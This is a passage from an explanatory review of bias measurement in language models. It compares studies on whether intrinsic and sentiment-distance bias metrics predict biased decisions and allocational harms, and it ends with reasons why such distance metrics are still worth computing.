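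*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in survey answers. A *marginal distribution* describes one variable alone, here the answers to one question. The researchers had a small model, Phi-3, answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as a member of each of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives. They either told the model which group to represent or used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model, each trained on one group's Reddit posts.

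OpinionGPT's answers to individual questions were closer to the real survey answers for eight of the ten groups. Williams and colleagues then checked which answers rise and fall together across groups. If groups that value family more also respect authority more, for example, the model's answers should show the same pattern. They computed the correlation between every pair of questions, once from the model's answers and once from the survey, and compared the two sets, with a score of 1 for a perfect match.

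| | OpinionGPT | Told which group to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Questions grouped into 12 topics | −0.02 | 0.24 |

Two random halves of the real survey scored above 0.99, so noise in the survey doesn't explain the low scores. The method with the better marginals was worse at reproducing the relations between answers, and neither method did it well. These results are indirect evidence about sentiment, and Williams and colleagues did not test combinations such as conservative women. But they show with real data that training can improve each distribution separately and still fail to reproduce the relations between them.

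### Do better scores predict less harm?

Early studies compared measures of a model's internal associations with its behaviour in a task. A common measure, WEAT, checks whether the model's vectors for some occupations are closer to "he" and those for others closer to "she". *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that WEAT and bias in applications rose together only in very restricted settings. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), some measures correlated strongly with bias in classifying people's occupations and others much less, but the comparison covered only five models.

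The choice of test data explains part of the disagreement. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took a measure that had predicted bias in a task well and recomputed it on a different dataset, where it explained only 2.5% of the variation. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) instead took the words for WEAT from the task's own data. Its correlation with bias in the task became moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but stayed low for detecting hate speech. Even where the correlation was high, a WEAT score of 0 left a gap of about 0.1 in the task.

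Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested the distances used for sentiment on ratings of candidates instead. Ten models rated résumés and essays, and the researchers simulated selecting the highest-rated candidates. They then correlated each bias measure with the gap in selection rates between groups.

| Measure | Résumés | Essays |
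|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 distance | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.79 |
| Difference in means | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The *rank-biserial correlation* compares every candidate from one group with every candidate from the other. It is the difference between the share of pairs in which one group's candidate scores higher and the share in which the other's does. It predicted selection best because selection depends on rank. If every candidate from group A scores 0.90 and every one from group B scores 0.89, the Wasserstein-1 distance is only 0.01, but an employer who picks the highest scores will choose nobody from B until everyone from A has been chosen. The distances did better on essays, probably because those ratings were less skewed and had fewer extreme values. An evaluator should therefore measure ranks as well as distances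 if somebody ranks people by the tone of texts about them.

Results from artificial prompts may not carry over to real tasks. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared three artificial tests of gender and occupation with three realistic tasks (bedtime stories, user profiles and language exercises). The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was the least biased of three sizes on every artificial test, but in only two of nine comparisons on the realistic tasks, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results on the realistic tasks were also inconsistent with one another. *HALF* (2025), which gives more weight to bias in high-stakes uses, found that models with low bias in one domain often had severe bias in another.

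A lower average can also come from biases that cancel. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) gave ten models sentences with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped ending, in English and in translation. In all seven other languages, every model's average stereotype score was lower than in English. But the scores for individual sentences were as far from neutral as in English, and a sentence's English score poorly predicted its score in translation (correlation 0.23, compared with 0.48 when Kumar reworded the English). The average therefore can't distinguish less bias from a different pattern of bias.

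A model can also score as biased even though the bias barely affects its decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight recent models to link Chilean surnames with universities and schools, then had them judge applicants whose files differed only in the surname. Seven models linked elite surnames with high status significantly more than they did common surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash put 62 percentage points more probability on high-status institutions for elite surnames than for common ones. Yet for five models, including Gemini, any effect of the surname on decisions was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

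The correlation between association and decisions was 0.20 across the eight models. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from clearly negative to strongly positive, and the decisions showed hardly any differences to predict. The result is better evidence that a strong association need not affect decisions than that association and decisions are unrelated. Like the other studies, this one measured model behaviour in constructed tasks, not harm to people. None of the studies tested whether a smaller sentiment distance protects anyone.

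### Why the distances are still worth computing

A distance metric can detect shifts that a reader would miss. Suppose sentiment scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the average for one group is 0.05 lower. Somebody who compares one letter about each group would find the disfavoured group's letter colder only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. With 1,000 independent letters per group, the gap is nearly four times its standard error. A shift this small could matter to a group if a model writes millions of letters.

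The measurement is quick enough to repeat after every change to a model. With the same prompts, settings and scorer, a developer can spot a new gap within hours, while a study of real hiring decisions might take months. The comparison on essays shows that distances sometimes track unequal outcomes closely, and the work on WEAT suggests that this happens more often when the test data come from the intended use.

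A large gap is therefore a good reason to look closer, even if it doesn't prove harm. The evaluator can start with the prompts that contribute most to the distance, read texts about both groups side by side with the names removed, and check whether the difference would affect what a reader thinks of the person or decides about them.
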